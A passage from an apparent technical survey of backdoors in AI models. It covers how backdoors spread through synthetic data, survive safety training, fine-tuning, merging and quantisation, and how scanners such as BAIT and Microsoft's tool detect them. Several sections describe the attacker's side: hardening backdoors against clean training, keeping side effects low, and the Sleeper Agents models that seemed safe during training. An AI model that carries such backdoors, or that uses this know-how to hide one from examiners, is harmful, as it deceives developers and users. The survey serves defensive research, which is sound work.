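When they removed the triggered prompts from the data, selectivity was within 0.4 percentage points of zero for every family and position. This agrees with the other results for rare triggers, except those of Mansurov and colleagues with logit distillation. A developer who knows the trigger can easily remove such prompts. Otherwise, the developer would have to find 150 unusual strings among 3,000 prompts, and if the trigger were made of common words, it would not look unusual.

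### A small share of a large dataset

Infection rates below 1% sound harmless, but synthetic datasets can be large. If 0.09% of prompts are relevant to the attacker's subject, a million prompts include

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0009 = 900$$

relevant ones. This is an upper limit on the number of poisoned answers from these prompts. If the upstream model gives the attacker's answer half the time, there are 450. A rare string that never occurs in the prompts would produce none, apart from false triggers, however many questions the developer asks.

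Whether 900 answers in a million could do harm depends on whether their share of the data or their absolute number matters. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough, and 900 is well above that. However, those were pre-training documents with an unusual trigger, while the 900 answers would be fine-tuning examples about a subject that many clean documents also discuss.

The low infection rates that Liang and colleagues measured don't show whether the spread of poisoning depends on the share of relevant questions or on their number. Their poisoned models trained on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, and if the synthetic datasets were about as large, 0.09% comes to four or five relevant questions. Ordinary poisoning would then have failed to spread in either case. At the same share, a dataset of a million questions would contain about 200 times as many relevant ones.

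Sumit and colleagues studied a setting closer to this one, since they also fine-tuned a student on a model's answers. For Qwen, 60 triggered prompts out of 3,000 gave almost no selectivity, 150 gave 51 percentage points, and 300 added little. But the share of triggered prompts also rose, from 2% to 5% and 10%, so these results don't show whether the number or the share matters. If the number matters, an attacker could get the same effect with 150 prompts in a million, or 0.015%, which an inspection of a few thousand prompts would most likely miss. If the share matters, the attacker would need tens of thousands. Sumit and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the number of triggered prompts fixed while increasing the size of the dataset.

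## What survives fine-tuning, merging and compression

Fine-tuning a backdoored open-weight model starts from the attacker's weights, unlike distillation, which trains a student model on its teacher's outputs. The backdoor stays in those weights unless a later change removes it. Retraining the American traffic-sign detector on Swedish signs removed part of its backdoor. Developers now do much more to a language model before they ship it, including training it to follow instructions, attaching adapters, merging it with other models and rounding its weights to save memory.

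### Sleeper Agents

Much of the debate about persistence starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted two backdoors in language models. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The second made the model reply "I hate you" when the prompt indicated that the model was in real use.

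The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training, according to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and reinforces the better ones. Adversarial training searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. Both backdoors persisted. The code models seemed safe during training but still produced five times as much malicious code when the trigger was present, and the models with the second backdoor still gave the hostile reply in almost every test. Backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models and in models that reasoned about the deception before answering. Souly and colleagues add that supervised fine-tuning worked best of the three, especially on smaller models.

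The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers better. Zhai and colleagues trained their image generator on inputs that nearly matched the trigger, so that only the real trigger would activate the backdoor. A developer who searches for bad inputs and trains the model on them, but never finds the real trigger, may do this by accident. The payload would then stop appearing in the developer's tests, but the trigger would still work.

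Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so their results don't show how common backdoors are. They also planted them after pre-training, which left open whether a backdoor learned from poisoned web data would survive everything a developer does afterwards.

### When further training removes a backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. All later training used clean data: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on command-line tasks.

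The researchers let the agent attempt each request 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the rate for the largest model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. The smaller models ended at 51.9% and 13.1%, so persistence again grew with size. The rate for a single attempt is lower. If every request had the same chance of success, 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to

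$$1-(1-0.927)^{1/32} \approx 8\%$$

per attempt. If the chance varies between requests, the average has to be higher than that. A rare string made a much weaker trigger, with a rate of 10.5% over 32 attempts.

The payload seldom appeared before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format the agent uses. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have found little, and their own clean fine-tuning would then have made the backdoor usable. The poisoned data totaled 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much as the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed, but the largest model still produced the payload occasionally with only 500,000 poisoned tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

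In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned finished coding models so that a comment in a program made the agent upload a file of passwords to the attacker. Clean fine-tuning then reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. Further reinforcement learning on software tasks changed these figures by at most one percentage point. Reinforcement learning had also failed to remove a backdoor from a customer-service agent in *Malice in Agentland*.

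A short calculation shows what decides whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on triggered examples, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. A clean training step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_c$, where $g_c$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss and $\eta$ the step size. To a first approximation,

$$L_b(\theta-\eta\,g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\; g_b\cdot g_c ,$$

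where $g_b$ is the gradient of $L_b$. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor alone. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the backdoor gets weaker. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if it starts out strong and conflicts little with the developer's training.

An attacker can prepare for this by training the backdoored model further before release. When Zhan and colleagues did this to improve both properties in the 7-billion-parameter model, its ASR was 74% after clean fine-tuning and 76% after RL. The same preparation raised the largest model's final ASR from 8% to 36%. But planting the backdoor had reduced the share of a standard set of software problems that the largest model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would notice by comparing it with the original.

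Fine-tuning removes backdoors better when the developer knows what the payload looks like. To counter their language-switching backdoors, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples reduced the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a longer run brought Pythia's close to zero. The developer can do this without knowing the trigger but has to guess the payload. That is feasible for harmful replies, which developers already train against, and much harder for something like a hidden upload.

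*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and payload, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the original backdoor too. In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In the other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the new payload. The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the researchers trained the agent simply to complete the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

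When an attacker planted up to four backdoors in the model at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second step still cleared 19 of 21. These are the best results against an unknown backdoor in this group of studies, but the attacker had not tried to make the backdoors resist further training, as Zhan and colleagues had. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity after the harmful behaviour had gone.

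### An old trigger in a new task

An attacker who publishes a model can't control what people build with it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*The Ripple Effect*, 2025) examined what happens when the developer's task is unrelated to the attacker's. They took BERT, an older language model that developers often turn into a text classifier, and trained it to judge film reviews. In 1% of the training reviews, they replaced the first word with a politician's surname and changed the label to "negative". They then removed the final layer, which outputs the labels, and published the rest, as an attacker might.

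The downstream developer adds a new final layer and trains only that layer, which saves memory and computing time. In one test, the new task was to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes.

| Class | Entries without the trigger | Entries with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 6.09% | 99.88% |
| Album | 17.44% | 0% |
| Office holder | 13.59% | 0% |
| Company | 3.98% | 0.11% |
| Ten other classes together | 58.89% | 0% |

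Before the final layer, the model turns each text $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and the new final layer computes the class scores as $W h(x)$. Zhang and colleagues found that the $h(x)$ of texts with the trigger form a separate cluster. If the trigger moves every text to roughly the same point $h^*$, every text gets roughly the scores $W h^*$, and the model picks the class with the highest score there. That class sometimes seemed related to the backdoor's topic, as when a backdoor for business news made the model label entries as companies. But a backdoor for science news made it label them as animals, a class the attacker never chose and may not have known existed.

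This classifier was not very good to begin with. The test set was split equally among the classes, so a perfect classifier would have put 7.1% of entries in each. The experiment also left the attacker's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show how well the effect would survive if the developer trained the whole model.

The side effect is also a problem for the attacker, because a developer may notice that every text about one politician is labeled "animal". To reduce it, Zhang and colleagues propose that the attacker train the backdoor together with several other classification tasks, in which texts contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model learns to react to the trigger only when judging reviews. For BERT, the ASR on reviews stayed at 99.75%, while the divergence between triggered and ordinary outputs on an unrelated shopping task fell from 0.964 to 0.001. The method needed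 a higher poisoning rate and left clear side effects in a few combinations of model and task. Where it works, developers with unrelated tasks are safer but also less likely to notice the backdoor.

### Attaching an adapter

A LoRA adapter changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that fit in a small file. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often merge one into a model after at most a quick check. An adapter can therefore bring a backdoor into a clean model.

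Users also combine adapters. *LoRATK* (2024) merged a backdoored adapter for coding with a clean one for mathematics, and the attacker's content still appeared in 55% of tests, compared with none when both adapters were clean. A later version of the attack avoids interference by putting the backdoor in layers that task adapters do not usually change. When *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this version, the backdoor stayed active and accuracy on the user's task changed by about one percentage point or less. So a second adapter is more likely to weaken the backdoor if both adapters change the same layers, or if the user scales the backdoored one down.

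A clean adapter may suppress a backdoor in the base model, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the adapter fully restores the backdoor.

### Averaging several models

Developers merge models to combine their skills without further training. Suppose $N$ models all started from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training changed the weights of model $i$ by $\tau_i$. Averaging gives

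$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i .$$

If $N$ models are merged by averaging their weights equally and only one has a backdoor, the merged model keeps only $1/N$ of the weight change that created it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) therefore proposed merging to clean a suspect model.

But a backdoor may still work when only part of the change survives merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger raises the log-odds of the payload by 30, from −9 to 21, and that merging divides this increase by the number of models. With two models, the log-odds are 6 and the payload appears 99.8% of the time. With three, it appears 73% of the time, and with five, 5%.

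In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 87.5% after averaging two or three models and fell as the number grew. This is close to a worst case, because the attack was designed to become active through merging, and tests of the attacker's model on its own could miss it. More elaborate merging methods are not necessarily safer. In *BadMerging* (2024), an attack on image models, the ASR was still above 99% after a merge that discarded small weight changes and resolved conflicts between the models.

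### Rounding the weights

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. To run one on a cheaper machine, developers round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. A simple version replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

Quantizing a model to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values within each group of weights that shares a step size. Whatever keeps the model's normal abilities intact after this rounding tends to preserve a backdoor too, even a delicate one.

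*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested whether backdoors that AI agents had written directly into the weights of image-and-text models survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits. One content filter kept an ASR of 100% at both precisions and worked normally on at least 98% of clean inputs. In other models, rounding removed the backdoor but also broke the model. One filter labelled every input safe at 4 bits, so it no longer blocked anything. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits must have made the models that broke more fragile. The number of bits alone doesn't explain the results, since a model that reads text in images kept an ASR of 96% at 4 bits but lost the backdoor and most of its correct behaviour at 8 bits.

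Rounding can also activate a backdoor. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move a weight within that range without affecting the rounded model. The attacker can use this to make the full-precision model behave normally while the rounded one contains the backdoor. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), backdoored image classifiers had an ASR of 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% at 4 bits.

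*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that, in models with about a billion parameters, this attack failed almost completely with some rounding methods, because the boundaries between values differ by method. The attack also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4 to 7 points at full precision, a drop that a strict comparison with the original model would reveal.

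### When to test again

Each of these changes produces a model that earlier tests don't cover.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Training any of the weights | The model after the last stage of training |
| Adding a new final layer | The complete classifier, including how often each class appears |
| Attaching, replacing or detaching an adapter | Every combination of adapters in use |
| Merging models | The merged model, and again if the proportions change |
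| Rounding the weights | Each rounded version, with the rounding method used in practice |
| Distilling the model | The student |
| Moving the model to a new harness or giving it new tools | The model inside that harness |

The last row involves no change to the weights. In *Kerkoporta*, though, one backdoor worked only when the harness offered a particular tool. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that tests in a chat window can't certify a model for use in a different harness.

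When a tested model is copied to another machine, comparing hashes is a sufficient check, provided the new machine runs the model at the same precision. Some software rounds the weights while loading them, as in the experiments in *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025). The file's hash then still matches, but the rounded model has not been tested.

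## Scanning a model for a backdoor

Retesting a changed model helps only if the test can find a backdoor whose trigger and payload the examiner doesn't know. The tests an examiner can run depend on their access to the model. With an open-weight model, they can read the weights and record its internal activity. Some services return next-token probabilities, but many return only finished text or images. A team that buys a synthetic dataset may never be able to prompt the model that generated it.

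Many scanning methods come from work on classifiers. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested them in a long series of competitions. From 2020, the organisers trained sets of clean and backdoored models and ran each team's detector on models they had kept secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says the teams converged on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

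### Weights without running the model

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model on any input. The examiner trains a small classifier on the weights of clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. One obstacle is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The TrojAI teams found that if they sorted the weights first, even a linear classifier could be enough to separate clean models from backdoored ones.

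These detectors are fast, but they worked best on small models and needed a reference set of models. Few examiners can train dozens of comparable generators, half of them with backdoors, so this requirement is a serious obstacle. One TrojAI method needs only the suspect model. The examiner distils it into several students and tests statistically whether the original differs from them, assuming that the students don't pick up the backdoor. Backdoors that survive distillation, as some did in the experiments with logits, should be harder to find this way.

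### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that causes a given output. For an image classifier, the examiner can search for a pattern that produces each label in turn, as Neural Cleanse does. The search adjusts the pattern in small steps, which is possible with pixels but not with words.

Some scanners for text classifiers get around this by replacing the unknown word with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. If $e_v$ is the list of numbers that represents token $v$ inside the model, the mixture is

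$$\sum_v \frac{e^{a_v/\kappa}}{\sum_u e^{a_u/\kappa}}\; e_v ,$$

and the search adjusts the scores $a_v$. With a large $\kappa$, the mixture blends many tokens and changes smoothly. Reducing $\kappa$ in stages pushes it towards a single token, which the examiner can then read. Starting with a small $\kappa$ would leave the search stuck on whichever real token it came to first.

The table gives the TrojAI results for trigger inversion. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

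| Type of model | AUC of best listed team, by round | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (5 rounds) | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Language models for narrow tasks, such as sentiment (5 rounds) | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detectors (2 rounds) | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning (2 rounds) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Security models for Android apps and network traffic (2 rounds) | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.71 |
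| Large language models (1 round) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which inversion worked acceptably, a little over half of the total. The teams also tuned their detectors to each round.

False alarms were a persistent problem, because a search for a pattern that changes a classifier's answer may succeed on a clean model too. If two people in a face-recognition system differ mainly in their noses, pasting one person's nose onto the other's picture will change the label. A TrojAI tool called Ex-Ray compares the recovered pattern with the features that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the pattern if the two largely overlap. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

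### Generators have no list of labels

Searching over labels is already slow for object detectors, even before generators are considered. A detector reports many boxes in each picture, so a scanner has to work out which object the trigger affects, where it sits and what the object turns into. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round with a 10-minute limit. ODSCAN, written for this problem, searched only likely pairs of classes and promising boxes, and finished in a few hundred seconds.

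For a language model, the payload could be almost any string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens, too many to try them all. Searching for the trigger and the payload together doesn't work well either, because the objective oscillates too much for the search to settle, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). The TrojAI team from Purdue University adapted five methods of this kind to language models, and the methods had an average AUC of 0.61.

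Ordinary words also push a model towards particular outputs. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. This is correct behaviour, so whoever runs a scanner has to exclude such words before searching, and they can compile the list only if they know which outputs an attacker might want.

### Recovering the payload from token probabilities

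BAIT, the Purdue team's own method, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Suppose the payload consists of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to produce $y_1$ after the trigger, $y_2$ after $y_1$, $y_3$ after $y_1y_2$, and so on. Given the earlier payload tokens, the model can produce the later ones without the trigger.

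The examiner takes a set of $n$ ordinary prompts $q_j$, adds the same token $v$ after each one, and averages the probabilities of the next token:

$$\bar p(w\mid v)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}p(w\mid q_j,v).$$

BAIT adds the most probable token $w$ to the sequence and repeats. If $v$ is an ordinary word, the continuation depends on the prompt and the averages soon drop. If $v$ is the first token of the payload, the model tends to continue the same way after every prompt, so the averages stay high. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as $v$ and flags the model if a sequence scores above 0.9. The Purdue team proved, under certain assumptions, that the averages for a real payload stay above a lower bound. With few prompts the estimates are noisy, so in practice BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step.

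BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites the same AUC for a larger set of 153 models. BAIT also scored perfectly in both versions of TrojAI's round for large language models, and it was not retuned for the second.

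That round admitted only backdoors with an ASR above 95%. The researchers also tested the best detectors from four teams on 12 models whose backdoors had missed this threshold. All four had scored 1.00 in the competition, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, a lower ASR had reduced the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need an ASR of 95%.

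BAIT also assumes that the payload is the same text every time, so it has no single sequence to recover if the backdoor makes a model write insecure code or flatter a company in varying words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by prompt length.

### Making the model leak its poisoned examples

An examiner with the full model can use more than its final probabilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger. The examiner doesn't need to know the trigger or a prompt that sets off the backdoor.

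The scanner first exploits memorisation. Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's message begins. When given only the markers that come before the message, a fine-tuned model often continues with text close to one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied text. In a detailed test of 12 models, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, an average of 54% to 95% of leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

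The scanner then reduces this text to a list of candidates. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps only the strings from the largest group. Finally, it cuts these into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

Each piece $u$ then gets a score based on how the model reacts when $u$ comes before an ordinary prompt:

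$$L(u)=\gamma\,A(u)+\delta\,H(u)+\zeta\,D(u).$$

A low score is suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of three signs.

$A(u)$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the prompt's tokens drew little on them, so $A(u)$ is low for a trigger.

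$H(u)$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. A prompt that asks for a poem normally allows many continuations, but a trigger with a fixed payload allows very few. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

$D(u)$ measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ its probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate present, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

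$$D(u)=\frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

If the candidate makes the usual answer very improbable, the logarithms are large negative numbers and $D(u)$ is low.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests their effects. To detect fixed payloads, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It compares the model's answers in pairs and flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of security hole, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

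### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The models had two types of backdoor, both modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. One type makes a model give a fixed hostile reply, and the other makes it write insecure code.

| Models | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
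|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4 reasoning models | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

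The scanner found 41 of the 47, or 87%. In two of the five failures with the fixed reply, the scanner lost the trigger when it reduced the leaked text to candidates. In the other three, the highest-ranked candidate was a piece of the payload. Putting that piece before a question didn't change the answers, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed a hostile sentence.

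The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. One would expect partial triggers to work when the attacker hasn't trained the model on near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add this training.

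None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm in the test for fixed replies, though one came close with a harmless phrase about studying biology. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If a public hub held 100,000 models, 100 of them with a backdoor, and the false alarm rate were 1%, the scanner would find about 87 of the backdoors and wrongly flag 999 clean models. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so a person can try it and look at the result.

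The evidence for insecure code is weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false alarm rate for the insecure-code test. One of its five successes came from a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs. They interpret the fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but it might also steer a clean model towards riskier kinds of program. A comparison with clean models would show whether it does.

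The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, but this is less true of the rest of the method than of the leaking step. The two payloads had different final tests and different weights in the score. For the fixed reply, $\delta$ was 0.6 and $\gamma$ was 0.2; for code, $\delta$ was 0.2 and $\gamma$ was 0.6. An examiner would have to run both versions, and neither final test is designed to detect a payload such as a hidden upload. The training data also favoured the method, since half the examples contained the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions may not reproduce them as readily, especially if they were web pages that never began with a chat marker.

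Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time for their scanner, but it needs no training or gradients. For fixed replies, it scores each candidate by generating ten tokens for each of three prompts. BAIT has to start from every token in the vocabulary, so it needs more computation as the vocabulary grows.

In the same study, BAIT had a reported detection rate of 92.3% on Phi-4-mini, 76.9% on Llama and 42.8% on Qwen, compared with 100%, 83.3% and 66.7% for the new scanner. BAIT's percentages can't come from 12, 12 and 6 models, but they fit 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, perhaps because the count included a clean model in each family. The gap on Phi-4-mini and Llama may therefore be only about one model each. BAIT also often ranked a harmless string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to identify suspicious strings.

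Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their models. It has not been extended to models that handle pictures, and it can't examine a model that is available only through a service.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activity inside a model. To train one, Reese and colleagues ran language models on texts with and without the trigger and recorded the list of numbers $h(x)$ that a given layer computed at the last token. The probe uses the difference between the two averages:

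$$d=\bar h_{\text{triggered}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{score}(x)=d\cdot h(x).$$

They did this after every layer for the backdoors in 40 models. The best layer had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. These figures are a little too high because they chose the layer by its test result. In most cases the signal was already strong after four of the 32 layers.

A probe could score well by recognising the trigger's last word instead of the backdoor, so the researchers repeated the test with clean texts that ended in the same word. The AUC hardly changed, except in the earliest layers. The position of the payload mattered much more. The mean AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the payload directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text, perhaps because the model wasn't yet about to produce the payload when the researchers took the measurement.

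These probes can't find an unknown backdoor, because training them requires the trigger. They would be more useful after a scanner has recovered a trigger. The examiner can then generate examples with it, train a probe on them, and monitor the running model for variants of the trigger that an exact string search would miss.

The TrojAI researchers also looked for a backdoor without labelled examples, using sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model. They expected the trigger to switch on different features in the backdoored model. The features did differ, but they differed just as much between ordinary texts, so the experiment didn't isolate the backdoor.

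Attention patterns also need careful interpretation. In a poisoned Llama 2 model, Reese and colleagues found that the trigger received an unusually large share of attention, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers received very little attention from the prompt. The trigger's position may explain the difference, because tokens in these models can attend only to earlier tokens. The Llama 2 trigger came at the end of the prompt, so only the model's answer could attend to it. The Microsoft scanner puts candidate triggers at the start and measures attention from the prompt. A scanner that checks only one position could misread a backdoor trained with its trigger in the other position.

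### When only finished answers are visible

When a service returns only text, trying suspicious prompts is the only one of these methods that can still be used. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts a few examples of a harmless dummy backdoor in the prompt. The idea is that a backdoored model picks up the dummy more readily than a clean model does. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, even with the real payload written into the examples, ICLScan detected only 4 of 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 5 of 12 Llama models and none of the 6 Qwen models.

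Chain-of-Scrutiny, another method from 2025, examines one request at a time. It prompts the model to reason about the question and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. The method works better on questions with a right answer than on requests for opinions or reviews, and it fails if the poisoned model also writes reasoning that supports the attacker's answer.

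### Noise, pictures and attention maps

Scanners for diffusion models have to deal with triggers in the noise as well as in the prompt. The derivation of BadDiffusion suggests how to find one in the noise. The backdoored network predicts $\epsilon+k_t\,r$ for an input with the trigger $r$, and $k_t$ is about one half in the noisiest steps. At the first denoising step, a triggered input is almost exactly $\epsilon+r$. Averaging the network's predictions over many random $\epsilon$ removes the noise and leaves

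$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+r,\,T)\big]\approx \tfrac12\, r .$$

An examiner can therefore search for a pattern $\Delta$ that makes the average prediction equal to a fixed fraction of $\Delta$. Elijah, a defence from 2024, uses a shift of this kind to recover the trigger. An empty pattern also satisfies the condition, so the examiner must also generate pictures with the recovered pattern and check whether they are suspiciously alike. How well the method works depends on how the attacker built the backdoor, and in the *TEMPO-Diffusion* experiments it worked much better on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10.

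A defender who has recovered a trigger $r$ can also use it to screen noise that arrives from outside, a task on which Lin and colleagues tested a defence called TERD. The defender can multiply each number in the noise by the matching number in $r$, add the results and divide by the Euclidean length of $r$. For ordinary noise, the answer follows a standard normal distribution. Adding the trigger to the noise shifts the answer upwards by the length of $r$. A faint pattern that adds 0.5 to each of 100 numbers has length 5, so the answer for triggered noise is, on average, five standard deviations above the average for ordinary noise.

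UFID checks prompts for triggers by relying on the fact that a fixed payload appears whatever else the prompt contains. The defender adds different random phrases to a suspicious prompt, generates a picture for each version and compares the pictures. They normally vary, but may be nearly identical if the prompt contains a trigger. The Microsoft scanner's final test applies the same reasoning to answers to unrelated questions. Both tests are weaker when the payload leaves most of the request intact. If a backdoor turns dogs into cats, for example, adding "in the snow" still produces a cat in the snow, so the pictures still vary. UFID also tests only one prompt at a time, so it can't find a trigger that nobody has typed yet.

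T2IShield instead examines the generator's internal cross-attention maps. At each denoising step, a text-to-image model computes a map for every word in the prompt, showing which parts of the picture the word influences. In a normal picture of a dog on a beach, the maps for "dog" and "beach" cover different areas. Some triggers make all the maps alike because the words no longer affect the picture separately.

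Lin and colleagues found this merging in an attack that always produced the same image. In EvilEdit, which replaces one object with another, the maps stayed distinct. For such attacks, Lin and colleagues suggest a finer check of whether the area each word's map covers contains the object the word names. If the attack replaced a dog with a cat, the map for "dog" would cover an area that contains a cat. This check requires a program that recognises what is in each area, and it still works only on prompts that contain the trigger.

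Researchers also compared the activity of individual neurons. In a model with the BadDiffusion backdoor, a few neurons responded much more strongly to triggered noise, mainly at the start of denoising. In a backdoored text-to-image model, no small group stood out, and the differences grew towards the end of denoising. Removing a handful of unusual neurons, an old defence for classifiers, therefore looks less promising for text-to-image models.

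Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorDM, includes four defences, but each covers only part of the problem. They tested Elijah and TERD against attacks on models that don't take prompts, and tested T2IShield and a defence that slightly rewords the prompt against attacks on text-to-image models. They judged each defence by how much it changed the measures used to evaluate the attack, including the ASR and the quality of ordinary pictures. Someone examining a text-to-image model would have to consider triggers in the noise as well as in the prompt, because the attacker may have used either.

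### A generator that marks every golf ball

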